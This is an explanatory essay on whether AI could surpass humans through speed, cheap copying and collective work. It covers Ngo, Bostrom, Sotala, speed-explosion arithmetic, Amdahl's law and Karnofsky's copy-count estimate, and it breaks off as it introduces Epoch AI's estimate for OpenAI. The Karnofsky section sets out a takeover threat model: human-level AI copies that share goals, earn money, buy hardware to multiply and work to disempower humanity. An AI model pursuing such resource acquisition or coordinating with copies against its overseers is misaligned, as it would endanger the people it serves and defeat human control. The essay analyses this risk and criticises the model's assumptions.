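# Speed, copying and collective work as reasons to expect AI to surpass humans

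## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of mental work a person can. Superintelligence is AI that does such work far better than people. Most accounts of how AI might get from one to the other involve better reasoning and better ideas. Some researchers think AI could surpass humans with much less improvement of that kind. An AI that reasons roughly as well as a capable person might run many times faster than a brain. Its owners could copy it cheaply, and the copies could share what they learn and work together in teams larger than any human organisation.

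Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a short version of this argument in the superintelligence section of *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo uses it to support a larger argument, which he calls the "second species" argument, that humanity could end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth if AIs become more capable than humans and do not want to obey them. The points about speed, copying and teamwork support the first premise of that larger argument, that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.

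### Models, copies and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights hold what the network has learned, and a network with its weights set is called a model. Training sets the weights. A computer gives the network examples or tasks, scores its output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to do work. In most current systems the weights stay fixed during inference, so the model does not permanently learn from the jobs it does.

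A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each running session of a model is called a copy, or instance. A model's weights are a file of numbers, so many copies can run from them at once, each on a different job. A copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, is called an agent.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, FLOP/s is the number of these done per second, and compute is the computing power available to train or run models. Training a large model uses a vast amount of compute, but the developer pays for it only once. After that, the developer pays only for inference on each extra copy. Ngo's argument relies heavily on this difference. He expects a duplicate of an AGI to cost many times less than training the original, because training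 usually involves running many copies much faster than real work would require.

### Ngo's reasons

Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A chess program is superhuman at one task because its designers optimised it for that task. This method doesn't work for a job like chief executive, because no one can supply millions of companies to practise on. An AI in that job would have to apply general skills it learned elsewhere, as people do. Ngo uses the term AGI for AI that can do this.

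Ngo starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because "greatly" is vague, Ngo instead requires a superintelligence to do better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated globally but had no help from other advanced AI. This standard is very demanding, since an AI could outperform every living scientist individually and still not meet it.

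Some of Ngo's reasons for thinking that AI could surpass humans concern a single system. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and Ngo points out that a speed-up of that size would by itself let an AI do in minutes or hours the thinking that takes a person years or decades. The figure compares components, rather than the thinking speeds of a whole AI and a person. A neural network could also be several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than a human brain. And evolution has had little time to select for modern skills such as mathematics, so Ngo expects that it left easy improvements unmade. Greater size and better design would make an individual AI cleverer, while greater speed would only let it finish the same thinking sooner.

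He then adds three factors that he expects to matter more as AIs grow more capable: replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs.

When Ngo wrote, copying an AI allowed it to do more tasks at once, but not harder ones. He expected that copies of an AGI could divide a difficult problem among themselves, as people do, and finish work that no single copy could manage. Following Bostrom's usage, Ngo calls such a group a collective AGI. Cultural learning, meaning acquiring knowledge from others and passing on one's own discoveries, would increase the group's advantage over its individual members. Ngo credits this ability with the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years and sees little reason to think humans have reached its peak. AGIs might surpass people at learning from others by much more than people surpass chimpanzees.

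In an earlier essay, *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo describes the group in more detail. Each member is generally intelligent by itself, so it can switch roles. The members are very similar and may start as identical copies. They cooperate roughly as human colleagues do, rather than being trained together on a single objective. These traits distinguish a collective AGI from one large network with specialised parts and from a system of AI services that each do one kind of job.

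Ngo expects a collective because further copies are very cheap once a developer has one AGI, and anyone who wants more work done has a strong incentive to run them. A mind of twice the size would need another training run, with no guarantee of the result. Ngo also supplies the best reason to doubt that the collective should be the default expectation. In the same essay, he grants that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Training shapes the parts of a single network to fit together, whereas separate minds have to talk. He repeated the point to Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, saying that one system trained as a whole should be more efficient than many systems trying to work together. His claim is therefore a prediction about what people will do with an AGI, and it can hold even if one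 larger mind would be the better design.

A crowd of AIs may coordinate badly. Ngo answers that AGIs will probably come to surpass humans at the skills that coordination needs, such as using language and modelling what others think. A collective can also redesign its own working arrangements, which is far easier than redesigning a brain. But the appeal to better social skills assumes that AIs out-think people at something, so anyone arguing from speed and numbers alone cannot use it.

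### Three thresholds

"Surpassing humans" can mean very different things that are easy to confuse, and three thresholds are useful for telling them apart. The lowest is surpassing one expert. The next is surpassing a large organisation, such as a big company or an entire research field. The highest, which Ngo uses as his test, is surpassing all of humanity working together.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, put numbers on the organisation threshold in *From AGI to ASI*. They use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is below the level of even one expert. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because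 otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

Suppose 20,000 experts work for ten years, which comes to 200,000 expert-years. If AI copies were only as capable as these experts, 200,000 copies at human speed would do that much work in one year. So would 20,000 copies with a speed multiple of ten, meaning that each does the same thinking as a person in a tenth of the time. The two groups are not equivalent in practice, because some of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another and extra workers cannot shorten them. Faster copies reduce the thinking time in those steps to a tenth, but adding more copies does not reduce it at all. The serial part is then the bottleneck, the part that limits overall progress when everything else is plentiful.

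Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, sped up by orders of magnitude, would amount to superintelligence, even if each stayed at human level. They are less sure that compute, money and natural resources can keep growing for long enough to run so many AIs. They treat how to organise such a collective as a separate problem.

### Advantages that need no better thinking

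Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms that a superior mind could take, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

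Bostrom held that each form could eventually bring about the others, so all of them could ultimately do the same things. Until then they suit different work. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would probably find it only a little sooner than one. This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable crowd can do, though the guide mentions an exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies from the same weights start out without that variety and would have to acquire it, for instance by working on different material.

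Readers discussing the guide raised a harder doubt about whether adding researchers speeds up progress. One of them had counted significant advances in science and technology between 1800 and 2000, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, about as fast as the number of scientists probably grew. This would mean that adding scientists did not increase the rate of advances, but the count probably exaggerates the decline because it came from lists of recognised advances, and only so many discoveries can become famous however many people make them. Whether AI copies would face the same problem depends on its cause. The reader who did the counting blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists produce. Copies that share knowledge well might avoid that. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom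 thick), found every new experiment far more complicated than the last and blamed the shortage of easy discoveries, which more copies would also face.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a fuller list. Uploads are human minds moved into software, which is so far hypothetical. The paper groups the advantages of digital minds under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds the handicaps of human reasoning that such minds might lack. Many of the items on the list do not require an individual mind to be a better thinker.

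| Sotala's group | Advantage | What it gives | Needs better individual thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster serial processing | The same thoughts sooner; a 10% edge is worth over a month per year | No |
| Hardware | More parallel processing and memory | More considerations in mind at once | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms | The same thinking for less compute, or better thinking | Sometimes |
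| Self-improvement | New mental modules | A built-in sense for code, say, like the human sense of sight | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Editable motivation | No boredom, fatigue or procrastination | No |
| Co-operation | Copying | A skilled worker at once, where a human takes two or three decades | No |
| Co-operation | Perfect co-operation | No free-riding among copies with the same goals | No |
| Co-operation | Better communication | Fewer misunderstandings and more information per message | Mostly no |
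| Co-operation | Transfer of skills | One mind learns and the rest acquire the skill | No |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from biases | More reliable reasoning | Yes |

An entry marked "no" can still be hard to achieve. Sotala concludes that copying needs little besides enough hardware, whereas perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills also depend on how easily people can understand and modify digital minds. Copying avoids part of this difficulty, because identical copies already have the same skills and should misunderstand one another less, as they attach the same concepts to the same words. Copies may still have different goals, however, and Sotala allows that copies of an uploaded human might co-operate no better than people do now.

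One objection is that corporations, universities and governments are already minds larger than a person, and that AGI would merely make them stronger. In reply to a version of this objection, Sotala argues that adding people gives an organisation more parallel thought but no more serial speed. Organisations also tend to lose efficiency as they grow, small groups inside them can take control of their goals, and a company cannot copy its best engineer. The objection does establish, though, that large groups of ordinary minds can do what no member could alone, even with these defects.

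### Humans and chimpanzees

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo uses the history of the human species as evidence for the power of collectives. He argues that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of people built up culture over many generations, which made the human collective far more intelligent, and not because any single human was intelligent enough to take over the world. A population of AIs might surpass humans in the same way, even if none of its members were a genius.

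Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group, not from upgrades to individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations without each person having to rediscover it. Writing and bureaucracy then moved some of the thinking into institutions. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and the accounting system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was. Their short essay argues by example, so it shows that the view is coherent more than it shows that the view is right.

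The reply is that human culture needed human brains. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but no number of them has produced a civilisation. In his 2021 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ngo noted that human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that the difference is larger in the frontal cortex. The two disagreed about how much this comparison showed. Ngo thought it unlikely that the basic workings of the brain had changed much, because the two species are so similar and separated so recently. He attributed most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to small adaptations that let humans learn useful skills from each other, and to culture, which accumulates only if learners copy their teachers accurately enough.

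Brains and culture can both be the cause. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, one participant draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to describe how they reinforced each other. Cooking and grinding food allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, larger brains supported more culture, and more culture favoured larger brains. Henrich also describes isolated peoples who lost the ability to make boats and other complex technology when their numbers fell too low, which shows how little a large brain can do by itself.

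This weakens Ngo's argument less than it might seem to, because he starts from AIs that already have human-level ability, including whatever it takes to build on another mind's work. It counts more against the hope of making up for weak individuals with large numbers. If copies cannot reliably follow, check and extend each other's work, a million of them are in the same position as the chimpanzees.

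It is less clear that the step from chimpanzee to human can happen a second time. The opening post points out that cleverer animals do not generally dominate less clever ones; leopards, for example, kill chimpanzees. Human dominance is a single case and may result from crossing some threshold. One participant says the threshold is accumulating culture at all. Humans have already crossed it, so on this view AIs could only surpass them by accumulating culture faster.

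By 2021 Ngo partly agreed with this. He argued that AIs train on human language and culture from the beginning, so later systems will not make large gains from acquiring a culture. This is in tension with the hopes he had placed in cultural learning a year earlier, but the two can be reconciled if AIs have already made most of the gains from having a culture and have yet to gain from having a better one. Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, suggested that AIs could have forms of "super-culture" that do not work with humans. Genewein and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously: people can share what they know only through the limited channels of speech and writing, while a digital mind's memory can be copied to another machine without loss. How much this helps depends on whether human culture develops slowly mainly because knowledge is hard to pass on or because it is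 hard to discover.

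## A human-level mind run at higher speed

In Ngo's comparison, transistors are four million times faster than neurons. A human-level mind sped up by that full factor would do a year of thinking in about eight seconds. *Superintelligence 5* summarises similar figures from Bostrom, in which computer components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster.

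Real models fall far short of this. In late 2026, large models write roughly 5 to 240 times as fast as a person thinks, depending mostly on the chips they run on. Much of that advantage disappears when a model needs more words than a person to reach the same answer.

### Why fast transistors do not make an equally fast thinker

One switch of a transistor is a very small part of a thought. For each token, a model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take roughly 100 to 600 billion operations.

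A computer can do many of these operations at once, but not all of them. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer depends on the output of the one before. Kimi K3, an openly available model with about three trillion weights, has 93 layers, so it must go through 93 successive stages of arithmetic to produce a single token. The brain's neurons are slow, but they all work at the same time, which a comparison of single components leaves out.

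The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte. The chip must then read 100 gigabytes for every token. If its memory delivers five terabytes a second, the model can write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip's transistors are. An operator can use each fetched weight for many users' requests at once, so this limit restricts the speed of one copy much more than the total output of all the copies.

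A language model of the usual design can read a long document in parallel, since the whole text is already there. But it has to write its own output, such as a proof, one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

Specialised chips mostly address the memory problem. Cerebras, a chip company, makes each chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into many chips. It puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, so the weights travel a much shorter distance. But 44 gigabytes is very little for a large model. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses the example of Kimi K3, with each weight stored in four bits. That comes to about 1.5 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 35 wafers. Running one copy at high speed therefore ties up a lot of expensive hardware.

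### How fast models write in late 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's model of that name at 45 to 49 tokens per second in November 2026, down from the firm's reading of 54 soon after the model's release in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also released in September, wrote 55 to 69 tokens per second, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Customers can pay double the price per token for a fast mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

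Specialised chips are much faster. In August 2026 Cerebras ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, which *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5. By October the company was reporting 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models with several trillion weights (Chieng).

Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8.3 a second. This is a rough figure because a lot of human thinking doesn't happen in words. By this measure, the two models on standard service run at about five to eight times human speed, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at 90 times, and a model writing 2,000 tokens per second at 240 times. The forecast *AI 2027* uses 50 times human speed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 100 times.

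But a model's token often accomplishes less than a person's, and this comparison treats them as equal. Today's leading models reason at length before they answer, and that reasoning uses tokens too. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinking at 8.3 tokens a second produces about 30,000 in that hour, so the model needed about 3 to 33 times as many.

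The following table applies GPT-5's token counts to three writing speeds. It assumes that the model spends all its time writing.

| Tokens per second | Multiple from writing speed alone | Time for a one-hour task at 100,000 tokens | Time at one million tokens | Multiple after counting the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 1.8 down to 0.2 |
| 750 | 90 | 2.2 minutes | 22 minutes | 27 down to 2.7 |
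| 2,000 | 240 | 50 seconds | 8.3 minutes | 72 down to 7 |

At ordinary speeds, a model that reasons as wordily as GPT-5 may be no faster than the person it replaces, and can be several times slower. On the fastest chips, it is still much faster. The token counts come from one model and one kind of work, so the multiples in the last column could be much higher or lower in other cases. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than we would expect from the time a person spends thinking. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same software tasks, which would raise the multiple.

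A model can also work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. Even at a person's pace, a model would do more than four years of full-time work in a calendar year, if it always had work to do.

### The speed explosion

So far the speed multiple has been a fixed number that depends on the hardware. In a more dramatic argument, the fast minds improve the hardware themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the speed explosion in *The Singularity* (2010), and he quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs do that work, those are two years as the AIs experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months.

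The intervals between doublings are 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on. Each is half the one before, so they add up to 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into that time.

The problem with this is easier to see partway through. After ten doublings, which take a little under four years, the AIs run about 1,000 times faster than at the start, and the eleventh doubling must take 17 hours. After 22 doublings, they reach roughly the four-million-fold speedup in Ngo's comparison, and the next generation of chips must arrive 15 seconds later. Someone must design, manufacture and install those chips and move the AIs onto them within that time.

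The calculation makes several assumptions, including that every doubling in speed takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes k times as much thought as the last, and the researchers think twice as fast each time, each interval is k/2 times as long as the one before. With a first interval of two years and k = 1.5, the total is finite, at eight years. With k = 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. With a larger k, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Nothing in the argument shows that k is less than 2.

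The argument for a speed explosion also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose the first doubling in speed takes two years, with eighteen months spent on thinking and six on building the machines. Faster minds shorten only the thinking, so the intervals become 2, 1.25, 0.875 years and so on, never falling below six months. Ten doublings take about eight years, against 20 at the original pace. Speed still rises a thousandfold within a decade, but it doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Sotala lists the time needed to build the computers as one bottleneck that could stop a speed explosion.

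The last assumption is that faster computers make faster minds. Sotala points out that recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from doing more operations in parallel. Doubling the number of processors does not necessarily halve the time a mind takes to finish a chain of thought.

Chalmers accepts that physics would also prevent endless doubling, whether through relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy. But he argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed could still rise far beyond the human level. This seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion than the one drawn from the infinite sum, and it leaves open how long the rise would take.

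Chalmers credits the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although the mathematics of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about something slightly different. Solomonoff's equations count machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including artificial members, as a multiple of its size at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on AI. Then:

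- dc/dt = R·x, so the community grows with the money spent and with what the money buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c, so computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Growth depends on the square of c, so the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive level of spending. This takes about 11 years with R = 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting prices adds machines worth a tenth of the original community. The equations don't require any one machine to think faster. Adding researchers has the same effect as speeding them up, as long as the work divides up without loss.

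Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He questioned the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever, since its fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought a hundredfold growth in the community during those 11 years was very likely.

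The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's version at once. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), a mailing list reply, he wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling. Yudkowsky himself gave up the scenario as a forecast in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), writing that it was not plausible because no one had justified an endless series of doublings at a fixed interval, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He also called it pessimistic, since it left out any increase in intelligence and any new kind of hardware.

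In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 rate. If he is right, the speed of the engineers' tools has only a modest effect on how fast chips improve. The speed explosion requires speeding up the engineers themselves, which no one has been able to try with people.

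### Work that faster thinking does not shorten

The six months spent building machines in the example above illustrate a general rule. The computer designer Gene Amdahl set it out in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, and Sotala applies it to digital minds.

Take a job that lasts one unit of time. A fraction f of it can be shared among n processors, and the remaining 1 − f cannot. With n processors the first part takes f/n and the second part still takes 1 − f. The whole job now takes (1 − f) + f/n, so the speed-up is

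1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 0.8 and n = 50, the job takes 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216 of its original time, so it runs about 4.6 times faster. As n grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches an upper limit of 1/0.2 = 5.

The same formula applies to a single fast mind, with f as the share of a job that consists of thinking and n as the speed multiple. A worker who spends a fifth of the time waiting for other things can get at most five times as much done, however fast the thinking becomes. Beyond a certain speed, reducing the waiting helps more than speeding up the thinking. Going from 50 times human speed to 500 raises the gain only from 4.6 to 5.0, while staying at 50 and cutting the waiting from a fifth to a tenth raises it to 8.5.

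The most common speed figures leave out the time a working agent spends waiting. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the time per task is the number of output tokens divided by the output speed, so it covers the model's own writing and the start-up delay of each request. It doesn't include waiting for a test suite to run, a web page to load or a person to decide whether to approve something.

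OpenAI provides some indirect evidence. In its timing simulations for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. The company also rewrote part of the harness, the software that passes commands from the model to the computer, to speed up computer use. Together, the new model and harness finished tasks in Mind2Web, another benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as before. So some of the time had been spent outside the model, though the combined figure doesn't show how much. If waiting took up ten of the 40 minutes in an OSWorld task, for instance, f would be 0.75 and an infinitely fast model would still need ten minutes.

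How much waiting slows a fast agent depends on what it is waiting for. Software tests run on computers, so faster computers or more of them can shorten many of those delays, but people are harder to speed up. To a mind running 100 times faster than a person, a colleague who replies in ten minutes seems to take almost 17 hours. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope with a slow outside world partly by living in a virtual one, but that only helps if its work is in the virtual world too.

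A fast mind can also make use of the time it spends waiting. Sotala reports that John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 by observing that the part of a problem that can be split among processors tends to grow with the size of the problem, while the rest stays about the same. Even if more processors don't finish the same job sooner, they can do a bigger job in the same time. Similarly, a fast thinker who must wait a week for an experiment could spend the week analysing earlier results and choosing the next experiment much more carefully, and might then need fewer experiments.

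A stronger version of this argument is central to an influential 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Natural selection can test a design only by producing it and letting it survive or fail. People can imagine what would happen instead, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to bring an equally large change. The benefit of faster simulation depends on how much is already known. Engineers understand building materials well enough for a simulation of a bridge to replace most physical tests, but a simulation of a poorly understood disease mostly reproduces the assumptions built into it.

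### Whether more time can replace better thinking

Bostrom argues that a quality superintelligence could do work that people in practice cannot. If he is right, a human-level mind may be unable to do that work however fast it runs, even if it never has to wait. Besides comparing humans with animals, he points to people who lack a particular mental ability that others have. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only gets faster doesn't become more intelligent. On this view, speeding up a human-level mind only makes it reach the same limits sooner.

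Human limits are partly limits of time. People give up, retire or die with problems unsolved that they might have finished with another fifty years of work, and a fast mind would have that time. The disagreement is therefore about how many hard problems need only more time, and how many need an idea that the thinker would never have.

Current models allow a small test, because users can change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at five reasoning settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work.

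| Effort setting | Score | Tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

The first step up used less than twice as many tokens and gained nine points. Tripling the tokens after that gained only five more. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped improving at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis recorded scores of 38, 43, 47 and 50 as effort rose, then 49 at the maximum.

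Switching to a better model raises scores more than giving the same model more time. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for November 2026, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, scored 65 and took 41.5 minutes per task, about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra took at its maximum. The last doubling of Astra's time had added two points, and another doubling with the same gain would bring it only to about 59, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the models themselves.

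The flattening is weaker evidence about human-level minds than it first appears. Some of the questions test knowledge, and more thinking can't recover a fact the model never learned. The tasks also take only minutes, so the results are little evidence about problems that someone works on for ten years. Today's models are also badly suited to very long thinking. GPT-6 Astra can take in at most about a million tokens at once. At 2,000 tokens per second, a model would fill that space in just over eight minutes and then have to work from notes or summaries. A person who studies a problem for a year gets better at thinking about it, while a model whose weights stay fixed keeps only what it wrote down.

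Chess gives a longer record. Chess programs get their strength largely from searching through possible moves, so faster hardware has the same effect as more time per move. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plotted the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Each gain of 100 points, enough to win about 64% of the time against the previous version, required multiplying these inputs again.

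If each doubling of speed adds about the same amount of skill, as it did for chess programs, then running a mind 50 times faster gives fewer than six of those gains. That is useful, but far less than making the mind 50 times better. The chess trend continued past the human level, though, and programs went on to beat every human player. An AI could therefore surpass people despite diminishing returns to speed, as long as more speed kept improving it.

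The case that more thinking time helps is strongest for work where a thinker can recognise a good answer without outside evidence. Chess is an example, because its rules are exact and a program can check a line of play by calculation alone. Much of mathematics and programming is similar. The case is weaker where the thinker needs evidence from the outside world to tell good ideas from bad ones.

Where extra time does help, a fast human-level mind could easily outperform one expert. Its one clear advantage over an organisation is that it can think something through more quickly. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a large company can react at once when an employee follows existing rules, but may have taken months to work out those rules. A mind running at 100 times human speed could do a month's deliberation in a few hours.

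Speed alone would leave a human-level mind well short of superintelligence in the amount of work done. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens per second, needed no more tokens than a person and never stopped would do about 1,000 expert-years of thinking in a calendar year. Genewein and colleagues set a standard for superintelligence that works out at about 200,000 expert-years per calendar year. The comparison may slightly understate what the fast mind could do, because it spends no time briefing colleagues. Solomonoff preferred two experts in the same head to two in the same room for this reason. Even so, the model would fall short by a factor of about 200, and at today's speeds most of that increase would have to come from running more copies.

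## Karnofsky's calculation of how many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2022 how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He published the estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to know whether AIs could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, so he imagined a single AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

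He took two numbers, with some adjustment, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute such an AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the training compute could pay for:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing again to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

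The 10^30 is a total amount of arithmetic, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the developer's machines performed it. If training took a year, those machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, they could run nearly 1.3 billion, but would use up the same total in three months. Karnofsky does not adjust for the copies running around the clock, which would let them work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time workers do in a year.

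Only the ratio of the two numbers affects the result, and both are very uncertain. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run the system is ten times higher than Karnofsky's. Changing only that figure would cut the total to about 30 million years. Karnofsky chose his figures to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and he thinks Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies.

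### Why training costs so much more than running

Karnofsky compares the system to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs very little to run on one computer. For neural networks, the difference can be explained more exactly by counting operations. For each token of training data, the computer does two operations per active parameter, as it does when writing a token, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. The backward part takes about twice as many operations as the forward part, so training takes about six operations per active parameter per token.

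If a model has N active parameters and trains on D tokens, training takes about 6ND operations and writing one token takes 2N. The training compute could therefore produce 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, regardless of the model's size. Training takes more compute than running one copy because the model processes far more material in training than one copy would read or write in many lifetimes.

This gives a way to check Karnofsky's ratio. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. The same compute could generate 60 trillion tokens. At 8.3 tokens a second, Epoch AI's figure for human thinking, that is about 230,000 years of running time, or about 1/1,400 of Karnofsky's total. To match that total, the developer would have to train on about 28,000 trillion tokens.

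The estimate of hundreds of millions of copies therefore assumes that the AI needs an enormous amount of training, which could happen if it learned mostly from long practice at tasks rather than from existing text. If a run like the one in the example were enough, the same amount of compute would support a few hundred thousand copies for a year. However, a developer may own much more hardware than one training run occupies, so counting the hardware directly is more useful.

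### From human-level skill to a civilisation-level problem

Many earlier accounts of AI overpowering humanity, including Bostrom's, involve an AI so intelligent that it can invent new weapons or manipulate people at will. Karnofsky argues that AIs with ordinary human ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. The several hundred million copies in his calculation would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each might have the skills of a scientist, software engineer or financial trader. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

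Although 5 to 10% is a minority, Karnofsky expects the population of copies to grow. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He concludes that if that many minds with human-like skills were trying to disempower humanity, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

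The conclusion assumes that the AIs want this and coordinate with each other, and Karnofsky leaves the question of why they would to later posts. One objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single group could dominate. He replies that if the AIs share goals that differ from ours, only the total number and resources of AIs and humans matter. That is right given the condition, but his argument then depends heavily on the AIs sharing goals, because a billion AIs that each serve a different owner are no more a single force than a billion people are.

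Karnofsky's arithmetic can also be used to estimate how much work the copies could do if they weren't hostile. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is equivalent to about 200,000 expert-years in a calendar year. Karnofsky's first batch would supply about 1,600 times that, before any adjustment for working hours. If each copy were as good as an expert and the copies could organise themselves, they would surpass any existing organisation by a wide margin. Surpassing all of humanity would require either the later growth or better use of each copy.

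### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a similar estimate of how many people's work OpenAI could do with GPT-5, counting only the tasks that the model was able to do.

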